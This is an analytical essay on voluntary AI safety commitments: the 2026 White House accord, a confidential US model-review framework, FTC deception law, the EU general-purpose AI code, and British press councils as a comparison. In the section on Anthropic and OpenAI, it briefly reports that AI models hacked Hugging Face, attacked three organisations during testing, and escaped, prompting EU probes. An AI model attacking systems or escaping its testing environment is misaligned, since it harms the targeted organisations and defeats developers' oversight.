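On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document was two pages long, including a page for signatures.

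Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, as Duball reported, though both had signed in 2023 and in Seoul. Their absence doesn't show whether they declined, wanted more time or were not asked. Zuckerberg said in a post, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that the leaders of every major American lab had made the commitment. That is true only if Amazon and Microsoft are not major labs, but both meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability test.

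The accord is addressed to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but it sets no threshold for what counts as frontier. It also does not seem to have required a good safety record. xAI and Anthropic signed the same text, although two months earlier the Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and xAI an F, having found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

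That text commits each signatory to four layers of control. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates for putting these layers in place, according to Reuters (*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from entering technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
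| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports from staff and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

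The accord requires companies to hire outside auditors, which neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul announcement did. The companies must hire them by the end of December, a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. Until those standards are written, the auditors can't say much about whether companies comply with them.

The accord also leaves each company a lot of control over its own audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can choose a lenient auditor, and two companies with the same weakness might get different verdicts. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could narrow these differences. But under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board committee and don't have to be published, so customers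 and rival signatories may never learn that a company has failed its audit.

The government has stated no penalty for companies that miss the December or January deadlines. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though it says that putting its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In early December, the first deadline was still weeks away.

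The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has used tougher language about incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning may carry weight with companies that depend on the government's goodwill, but the task force didn't specify what a company would lose. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February, just after the companies' final deadline. That would be a natural time to name any company that had fallen behind, though the White House has not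 promised to do so.

### The unpublished review framework

Eight weeks before the accord, the White House had shown AI companies another voluntary scheme. It came from an executive order of 2 June 2026, issued after a rapid rise in models' hacking abilities had alarmed officials. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified test of those abilities to determine which models count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a process for developers to voluntarily give the government such a model before release.

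Officials presented the resulting framework on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees, along with some smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework itself was discussed. The White House said it had no plans to publish the text, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

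According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a model qualifies under the framework only if it is closed (users can send it requests but cannot obtain its weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, and the tests behind the decision may be classified.

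A developer can submit a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the government keeps it in a high-security environment, logs access in detail and reportedly limits its use even by the developer's own staff. Some "trusted partners" also get early access to the most powerful models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who these partners were and whether any foreign government would qualify. Early access could help a partner repair its own systems before hackers can use the same model, but there are no published criteria for becoming a partner.

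The framework thus limits which models and which partners are admitted, and outsiders cannot see the rules for either. A developer whose model the government declines to review may never learn which criterion it did not meet, whereas a rejected applicant to the Frontier Model Forum can compare itself with the published criteria.

Smaller and open-weight developers told Nolan they could lose customers if they were left out. A bank or hospital looking for a safe choice may prefer a model the government has examined and treat the review as official approval. Some open-weight companies were unsure whether they could submit a model. If buyers start to favour "government-approved" models, the scheme will protect the large closed developers from competition, whether or not that was the intention.

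The opposing view is that exclusion helps companies trying to catch up, because they avoid a possible month's delay, the work of preparing a submission and the restrictions on their staff. If a model sells steadily for a year before a better one replaces it, a month's delay costs its developer about a twelfth of the model's sales. An open-weight developer that lost a smaller share of its sales to reviewed models would be better off excluded.

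A weakness of this argument is that the framework is voluntary, so eligible developers can also avoid the delay by declining the review. Giving open-weight developers the same choice would burden them only if the government or their customers held a refusal against them, which would make participation less voluntary than it appears.

There is some reason to think that companies are under pressure to take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The executive order says it creates no mandatory licence. But in June the government had used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, and it restored access only after working with the company on their security. According to the Future of Life Institute,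 similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. A developer that refuses a voluntary review therefore knows that the government can delay a release in other ways. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

It is much less certain that the review attracts customers. The government has not published a list of reviewed models, so buyers depend on what developers announce, as Google did in July when it said it had given the government early access to a model. The complaint is plausible, but it is still a prediction. Nobody has produced evidence that an open-weight developer lost a contract because its model was ineligible, and in August the framework was too new for such evidence to exist.

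The exclusion also leaves a safety gap. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot worry officials in Washington but fall outside the framework, and Chinese companies have little reason to seek the American government's favor anyway. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. That would answer the American developers' complaint, but it would cover foreign developers only if they chose to take part.

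### When a broken promise counts as deception

None of these schemes has its own penalty for a company that breaks its pledge, but American consumer law may provide one. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect a decision such as what to buy. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

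AI safety promises are voluntary, but once a company advertises one, the FTC can treat it like any other claim about a product. If an accord signatory tells customers that an outside auditor is checking its controls when it has hired no auditor, it has made a false statement of fact about its present conduct. A customer such as a hospital could well have relied on that statement.

The FTC has brought a case like this over an industry code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body for online advertisers. The FTC did not need that body to expel Google or even to complain. Such a case offers a way to punish a signatory when a pledge's sponsor cannot or will not.

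The Google case also shows a limit of the remedy. The FTC could demand that payment because Google was already under an order from 2011 and had, according to the agency, violated it. A first deception under Section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, often with years of supervision. Large fines generally come only if the company breaks the order, as when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped the agency from going straight to court under one section of the act to recover consumers' money. A company planning to break a safety promise once may therefore face an expected fine close to zero.

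Many safety promises are also hard to judge under the legal test. The promise to empower safety teams in the 2023 commitments, for example, is too vague for anyone to prove false. A promise about the future is not deceptive just because the company later changes its mind, although it may be if the company never intended to keep it. A developer that openly removes a promise to pause from its framework before it needs to pause has protected itself fairly well. A company faces more legal risk if it keeps the old text on its website while ignoring it, or quietly edits the text and lets customers believe nothing has changed.

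Mistral, for example, has not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Anyone can see this, so the company could argue that no reasonable customer thought it had one. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to buyers, even though Mistral made it to two governments at a summit. The FTC's case would be stronger if Mistral had told American customers that it complied with the Seoul commitments.

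The FTC also has to find the deception before it can act. If auditors report only to a company's board, the agency may never see the evidence unless an employee comes forward. The agency can choose which cases to bring, and private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act. An administration that has told AI companies to police themselves may be reluctant to see one prosecuted for doing it inadequately. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws, and some of those laws also let customers sue.

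Deception law also gives companies an incentive to promise less. A precise commitment with a date is easier to enforce than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer will prefer the vague one. The December statement contains both kinds. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December, and a court could check whether they did. But the statement says only that their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January, so a committee that meets in March may well have kept the commitment.

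## The European code for general-purpose AI: open signature with a law behind it

The American pledges depend mostly on goodwill, with consumer law as an uncertain fallback. In the European Union, many of the same companies have legal safety duties under the AI Act. The Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops one and puts it on the Union's market under its own name. A provider has the same duties whether or not it signs the code of practice.

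Article 53 of the Act requires all providers to keep technical documentation, tell the businesses that build on their models what the models can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training material. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Providers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from intruders.

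The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security covers Article 55. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. More than 1,400 people took part in the consultations.

Lawyers have disagreed about how much protection the code gives. Its text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", while the law firm UGGC Avocats wrote in *AI Act* (2025) that adherence should bring a presumption of compliance. The Act reserves that presumption for companies that follow formal European standards, which don't exist yet. A signatory could therefore follow the code faithfully and still be found not to comply with the Act.

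### Signing and leaving

A company can sign only some chapters of the code. A provider with no systemic-risk model may still sign the safety chapter if it names the models it will apply it to. Signing signals an intention to adhere to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission's instructions contain no procedure for refusing a signature, but they imply one ground for refusal, since signatories must be current or potential future providers of general-purpose models. The Commission adds names to its public list only "as signatures are confirmed", so officials presumably at least check who has signed.

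The instructions contain no procedure for removing a signatory either, yet some names have disappeared. An earlier version of the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 28 names besides xAI, and a later version has 21. Eight small firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, no longer appear, and AI Studio Delta has been added. Neither version gives a reason. The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have decided that they were not model providers and had no prospect of becoming one. If the AI Office removed them for that reason, the code does restrict membership, but based on whether a company provides models or might do so, rather than on how careful it is.

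A signatory that departs from the code has not necessarily broken the law. The AI Office promised to treat incomplete implementation as good faith and to help during the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026. A signatory that now ignores one of the code's measures can't use the code as evidence for that point and has to show in some other way that it meets the Act. If it can't, the Commission can order corrective measures. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explained.

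Withdrawing from the code doesn't cancel any of this. A company would have to leave the European market to escape the Act, and even leaving might not end a case about its past conduct.

The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A company that dislikes a stricter text can also decline to sign it, without withdrawing from the code.

### What a signature changes

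| | Signatory | Provider that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | Same | Same |
| Proof of compliance | Follows the code's measures | Chooses its own measures, reports them to the AI Office and explains why they are adequate |
| Supervision | The Commission concentrates on whether the company follows the code | The company may face more requests for information and for access to its models |
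| Fines | The Commission may count adherence in the company's favour | No credit for adherence |
| Signatory Taskforce | May join | May not join |

The Commission suggests that non-signatories explain their measures through a gap analysis, which compares what they do with what the code recommends. A company therefore gains less by refusing to sign, because it may still have to measure itself against the code and will need staff who know it well.

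Signing the code reduces paperwork, but the Commission has not estimated by how much. A ready-made documentation form could be a good reason for a small developer without a legal department to sign, but it would make little difference to a company the size of Meta.

The effect on fines could be worth more to a large company. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reported that adherence may be a mitigating factor, but the Commission has not announced how large the reduction would be. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion, so a 10% reduction would save it €300 million. If the company puts its chance of such a fine at 1% a year, the reduction is worth about €3 million a year, or less if it expects a smaller fine. Some countries give publishers a comparable legal incentive to join a press council.

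### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the code's signatories, the Signatory Taskforce. Any signatory can join, and most have, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A document called the Vademecum contains the rules of procedure and the list of members.

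The taskforce's role is advisory. Members discuss how to apply the code, comment on guidance that the AI Office is preparing, and consider new research. They may also hear from outsiders. None of the tasks Werner describes gives members a say in who may sign the code or who should lose signatory status. A company's competitors therefore can't vote to keep it out, which avoids many of the problems that bodies whose members control admission face under competition law.

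The AI Office must convene the taskforce at least once a year and can call more meetings, including at members' request. The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* dates the fourth meeting to 17 July.

Membership is open to signatories in general, and Werner describes no separate class for companies that signed only one chapter, so xAI appears to be eligible. It is less clear whether xAI could take a full part in every discussion. The July meeting covered both safety and copyright, and if partial signatories attend the whole meeting, xAI could comment on how others should apply a copyright chapter that it declined to sign.

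The taskforce is the main benefit reserved for the code's signatories. Members learn early what the regulator expects, and they can influence its guidance before a draft reaches the public. The advantage is limited, because the AI Office still holds public consultations and has promised to publish summaries of the meetings, leaving out commercial secrets. Any eligible company can also join the taskforce by signing the code.

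### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler took the requests as a sign that the office expected companies to have signed the code by then or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

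Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. The office can fine a company for a misleading reply, and if the answers are insufficient, it can run its own evaluation of the model.

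In the second set, the AI Office seems to have chosen companies by their conduct, whether or not they had signed. Signing may still have helped indirectly. The office had offered to work closely with signatories during the first year, so they could more easily enter the informal talks that let a company avoid a formal request.

### Anthropic and OpenAI: full signatories

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code and are still on the Commission's list. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing.

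In October, the Commission asked both companies about these incidents. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The case may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. Some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quoted a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is a broad reading of the Act, and the companies might well challenge it in court.

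Signing has not kept the regulator away from either company. Signing might reduce a fine, but it also gives the Commission a detailed list of measures both companies accepted, which investigators can compare with their conduct.

### xAI: one chapter

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. When it announced this in July 2025, it called the copyright provisions an overreach and complained that other parts of the rules would harm innovation. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Commission still lists it separately from the other signatories.

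xAI's choice of this chapter was strange, given that the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F for safety a year later. xAI may have judged that the copyright chapter, which affects how it collects training data, would burden it more.

The Commission can also act against Elon Musk's companies under other laws, whichever chapters of the code xAI signs. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of his social network X under the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) noted. The investigation concerned X's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, after sexually explicit manipulated images had appeared on the platform.

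### Meta: no signature

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also predicted that it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe.

The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations. The Act requires a provider to have a copyright policy, and the code's copyright chapter also asks for a point of contact and a complaints service for copyright holders. The Commission sees these as sensible ways to carry out the policy, but a company that would not otherwise have set up a complaints service may see them as a new burden. Kaplan's argument is stronger on detail than on legal duty, because a company can decline the code and propose a different method.

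Meta had still not signed the code on 30 July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), and it is missing from the later list of signatories. It has, however, signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content (European Commission, 2026).

Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October 2026 without saying whether it would publish the weights. That choice probably matters less to Meta's obligations under the Act than Constantin (2026) suggested in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Constantin argued that it would decide those obligations, because Article 53 excuses free and open models from some documentation, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Meta claims that Muse Wonder matches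 ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, and a model that good almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

The release date matters more, because models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The delay doesn't apply to Muse Wonder.

Nothing public suggests that Meta has suffered for refusing to sign. The Commission has not named the companies that received the August requests, so Meta may have had to answer more questions than its competitors. But the first two companies reported to face formal proceedings had both signed the full code.

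### Whether such a code needs to exclude anyone

Because the duties come from the Act, the European code has little need for expulsion. If the AI Office expelled a signatory, the company would have the same duties and more paperwork, and the office would have the same powers over it. Admitting a careless company is also fairly safe, because signing doesn't protect it from investigation. The code can therefore stay open to risky developers that a selective body would exclude.

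Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, whether or not the provider has signed the code. The provider would then lose its European sales of the model, which is a harsher exclusion than losing a place on a list of signatories.

All this depends on enforcement. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion could save €20 million a year by neglecting its duties. The maximum fine is €300 million, so a 1-in-15 chance of having to pay it would cancel the gain. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, it would take a 2-in-3 chance.

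The Commission may struggle to reach even the lower figure for technical violations. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Large fines are also politically risky. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and threatened a response. Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission had not announced a fine under the new powers.

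Signing the code by chapter does not let companies choose their legal duties, although some object that it does. xAI left out the copyright chapter and so gave up an easy way to prove that it complies with the copyright rules, but it still has to comply with them. According to PYMNTS, developers had asked for the option to sign by chapter, and many people in the creative industries were wary of it.

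In practice the critics have a point. The Act's language is broad, and the code turns it into specific measures. A company that skips a chapter can follow its own, perhaps generous, reading of the law until the AI Office challenges it. With 36 evaluators and dozens of providers, a challenge could take years. Meanwhile, the company loses only the benefits tied to the chapter it skipped.

An all-or-nothing rule would end this selective signing, but with such a rule, xAI might not have signed even on safety, where a failure could do the most damage. It would be better for the AI Office to check the skipped chapters first. The office could ask every partial signatory for a gap analysis on the chapters it left out, and publish the parts that contain no trade secrets. Copyright holders could then see what xAI does in place of the measures it declined.

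## Press councils: what happens when a publisher leaves

A newspaper that leaves a press council often answers only to the courts, so press councils show what happens when a member leaves a voluntary body that no regulator backs. An AI company that leaves the European code, by contrast, must still obey the AI Act.

A press council hears complaints about newspapers and magazines. Publishers fund it, accept a code of conduct on matters such as accuracy, privacy and harassment, and print its rulings when they lose. Someone whom a newspaper has misquoted can get a correction without hiring a lawyer. Publishers generally prefer a council to a state regulator, because a government with the power to punish inaccuracy might use it to punish criticism. Libel and privacy law apply whether or not a publisher belongs to a council, but suing is expensive, and some stories that break the code are legal.

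The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) served as Britain's press council from 1991. By 2011 it consisted of seven editors and ten members of the public. The Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), a board of senior newspaper and magazine executives, funded it through a voluntary levy on publishers, based mainly on how many copies their titles sold and how often they appeared. The industry had paid £33 million for the commission's work by the start of 2011, according to PressBoF (2011).

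### Northern & Shell stops paying

Richard Desmond's company Northern & Shell published the Daily Express, the Daily Star, their Sunday editions and OK! magazine. It stopped paying the levy twice, and the results for people who wanted to complain about its papers were very different each time.

The first time, from January 2008 to February 2009, the company withheld nearly £200,000 after a row over fees at a separate trade association. It was free riding on its competitors' contributions, but complainants were no worse off because the PCC kept ruling on complaints about the Express papers.

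In November 2010 the company wrote to tell the PCC that it would withdraw from 1 January 2011. PressBoF tried to persuade the company to stay but failed, and on 11 January it announced that it had excluded the company's titles. The PCC would no longer handle complaints about them.

In a letter to Desmond the month before the announcement, PressBoF (2010) acknowledged that the company was leaving by its own decision, although the announcement itself reads like an expulsion. The Press Complaints Commission's *PCC statement on Northern & Shell's withdrawal from press self-regulatory system* also treated the refusal to pay as a withdrawal. Because the company had already resigned, the exclusion did it no further harm.

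The PCC told a campaign group that the company's stated reason was money (Slattery 2011, *PCC budget not hit by Northern & Shell*). If the earlier arrears are a guide, the levy came to about £175,000 a year. Desmond evidently thought membership was worth less than that plus the trouble of answering complaints. The PCC didn't suffer much, since it had already fixed its 2011 budget and expected no cut.

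The people the papers wrote about lost out. *Richard Desmond's titles excluded from PCC regulation following unpaid levy* reported that the PCC still offered to help them word a complaint but would not rule on it. *Express corrects claim on Incapacity Benefit* (2011) describes an early case in which Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, pointed out that an Express report relied on official figures that did not exist. The paper corrected the report within weeks, so a publisher outside the code doesn't necessarily ignore it. But the Express was now judging complaints against itself, and it continued to do so until the PCC's successor opened in September 2014.

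### What Leveson recommended

The British government set up the Leveson Inquiry in 2011, after journalists at the *News of the World* were found to have hacked people's voicemail. In November 2012 its *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press* judged that the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) had never really been a regulator. The PCC mediated between papers and complainants, but when they settled it didn't record whether the paper had broken the code, so nobody knew how often papers broke it.

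Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that no new system would be effective enough unless it covered every significant news publisher. Nearly all his witnesses agreed. Paul Dacre, who edited the Daily Mail, called the Express group's departure a "body blow", and a former PCC chairman said that self-regulation could not survive if a major publisher refused to take part. The cabinet minister Michael Gove was an exception, and seemed untroubled by papers remaining outside any system. Few of the witnesses who agreed with Leveson could explain how to get every significant publisher to join without compelling them.

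Leveson also wanted the regulator to be independent of the papers it judged. PressBoF had influenced the choice of the PCC's chairman, and serving editors sat on the commission and on the committee that wrote its code. Defenders of this arrangement pointed out that doctors sit on panels that discipline doctors. Leveson answered that there are so few national editors that any who sat on a panel would know the people they were judging and have views about them. The same is presumably true of the six companies on the Frontier Model Forum's board.

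Lord Black of Brentwood, PressBoF's chairman, proposed a replacement for the PCC to the Leveson Inquiry. His draft gave the industry's funding body absolute discretion to refuse a publisher membership. Black said this was to keep out pornographic magazines, which would attract complaints about taste that the code didn't cover. The inquiry's *Analysis of the Model Proposed by the PCC and PressBoF* rejected this, because a regulator can easily dismiss complaints outside its code, while absolute discretion could let the funding body shut out a publisher for commercial reasons. Leveson thought membership should be open to the whole industry on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

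Black also proposed rewards for joining. One was to restrict press cards to journalists whose employers had signed up to an ethical code, but in July 2012 the UK Press Card Association fell short of the 75% majority needed for the change. Critics had called it a form of licensing, and reporters could have lost their accreditation because of their employers' conduct. Another idea was for the Press Association, the national news agency, to offer non-members different terms. That raised a competition law problem, which had already come before American courts in a case involving the Associated Press, another news agency. The remaining ideas were a quality mark and unspecified help from advertisers. Leveson found nothing in the package that would persuade a publisher that didn't already want to join.

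### IPSO's contract

Most of the industry went ahead with its own body, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). In late 2025 IPSO (2025) counted more than 100 publishers and over 1,800 titles in its membership, and announced a new member, Roch Valley Radio. The Express and Star papers now belong to IPSO. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* noted that the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Independent and the Evening Standard do not.

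Those four should not be taken for the industry's laggards. When Black's plan was under discussion, editors at the Guardian, the Financial Times and the Independent had wanted to consider whether the new regulator needed some backing in statute. Adverse selection predicts that careless firms will crowd into a weak body. Here, some of the firms that stayed out had been open to a stronger one.

Every publisher that joins IPSO signs essentially the same contract, the *Scheme Membership Agreement* (2025). It covers newspapers, magazines and electronic services that are based in the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands or the Isle of Man, or that target readers there. The contract contains no test of past conduct, but it requires the publisher to follow the Editors' Code, cooperate with investigations, report on its compliance each year, and belong to the Regulatory Funding Company, through which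 members pay for IPSO.

Leaving IPSO is slow. IPSO describes the contract as lasting five years, but under the 2025 text a publisher can first leave on the sixth anniversary, and must give at least twelve months' notice. A publisher whose contract took effect in January 2026 could leave in January 2032 if it gave notice by January 2031. If it missed that date, it would have to stay until January 2037. IPSO can enforce its powers against a publisher until the contract ends, even if the publisher announces that it has left. A publisher keeps any liabilities it incurred before leaving, so it can't escape a fine by resigning. Once it leaves, it must take down its IPSO badges and tell its readers that IPSO no longer regulates it.

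Members can also leave faster in two ways. A member can sell a title to an owner outside the scheme, and need only "encourage" the buyer to join. Leveson had called this a weak link when the draft contract still required "all reasonable endeavours". Any publisher can also leave on seven days' notice if IPSO applies for official recognition under the Royal Charter, the test of independence that followed Leveson's report, unless the industry has agreed to the Charter's terms. The contract therefore makes leaving much easier if IPSO submits to outside inspection.

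Members can also block changes to the rules. To change its main regulations, IPSO needs the consent of the funding company and 66% of the votes that publishers cast, both overall and in at least two of three sectors (national papers, regional papers and magazines). A publisher's votes are proportional to its subscription. Publishers with just over a third of the votes cast can therefore block a tougher penalty.

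### IPSO's sanctions in practice

IPSO can and does require papers to publish corrections. In 2026 Misan Harriman, then chair of London's Southbank Centre, complained about articles on his comments about the rise of the political party Reform UK. The Express website had stated as fact that he compared the party to the Nazis. IPSO found this misleading, and the site changed the headline and added a correction, according to Press Gazette's *Misan Harriman coverage*. Between 2011 and 2014, Harriman would have had no independent body to rule on his complaint about the Express article.

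IPSO's rules allow stronger penalties. The maximum fine is £1 million, and *The Leveson Report*, by the law firm CMS, noted that Leveson had recommended the same ceiling. The membership contract leaves the amount to separate guidance, on which IPSO's board consults the funding company. IPSO can also terminate a publisher's contract as a sanction. But it can impose fines and other sanctions only after a standards investigation, which is a formal inquiry into a publisher's conduct that goes beyond a single complaint.

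IPSO had never opened a standards investigation by May 2026, nearly twelve years after it began, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026). It had never fined anyone either. Expulsion as a sanction also requires a standards investigation, so IPSO can't have expelled a publisher as a sanction under these rules, and there is no public record of an expulsion. The panel added that IPSO cannot make a publisher apologise.

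One reason may be the threshold for an investigation. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026) points out that breaches must be both serious and systemic, and argues that either should be enough. The Jewish Chronicle case shows how IPSO prefers to proceed. In 2024 the paper published a series of disputed articles by a freelance journalist about the war in Gaza. IPSO looked into the circumstances, decided that the paper had acted swiftly by removing the articles and apologising, and worked with it in the first half of 2025 without opening a standards investigation. That may have been a sensible response to a paper that had admitted its mistake. But if IPSO handles every serious case this way, other publishers have little reason to fear the million-pound fine.

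The panel's figures for ordinary complaints are these:

| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld at a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 |

(The 2025 figure for investigations leaves out 191 duplicate complaints, which IPSO had not counted in earlier years.)

IPSO upheld about one in seven of the complaints it investigated, and others ended in a settlement. A settlement leaves no finding on whether the paper broke the code, which was one of Leveson's complaints about the PCC. Critics often point out that IPSO upheld fewer than 1% of the complaints it received each year, but that is a poor measure because organised campaigns can produce huge numbers of complaints about a single story. In the Harriman affair, people using a form on a campaign website sent IPSO more than 100,000.

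The critics aren't neutral. The Press Recognition Panel oversees a rival system, and Sparkes and Chivers were writing for Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter press regulation. But the absence of fines and investigations doesn't depend on their interpretation. In the first section's notation, IPSO's F is large and a publisher can't avoid it by leaving, but p, the chance of paying, has so far been zero.

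### Impress and the Royal Charter

Impress is IPSO's much smaller competitor, with more than 200 publications. Membership starts at £50 a year, so a local website with one editor can afford to join. Members sign a contract to follow its Standards Code. The ICO's *Complaining to the Independent Monitor for the Press (IMPRESS)*, a guide from Britain's data protection regulator, explains that Impress takes complaints only about its own members. Members must also go to arbitration over some legal claims, including harassment and misuse of private information, if Impress finds the case suitable. The arbitration follows rules published by CIArb, a professional body for arbitrators.

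Impress differs from IPSO mainly in that a body outside the industry checks it. A Royal Charter of 2013 created the Press Recognition Panel, which decides whether a press regulator meets 29 criteria on matters such as independence, funding and complaints handling. One criterion, which takes up Leveson's point about admission, requires membership to be open to all publishers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The panel recognised Impress in 2016, and its *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) found that Impress still qualified. IPSO has not sought recognition, and the panel thinks IPSO would fail as it stands.

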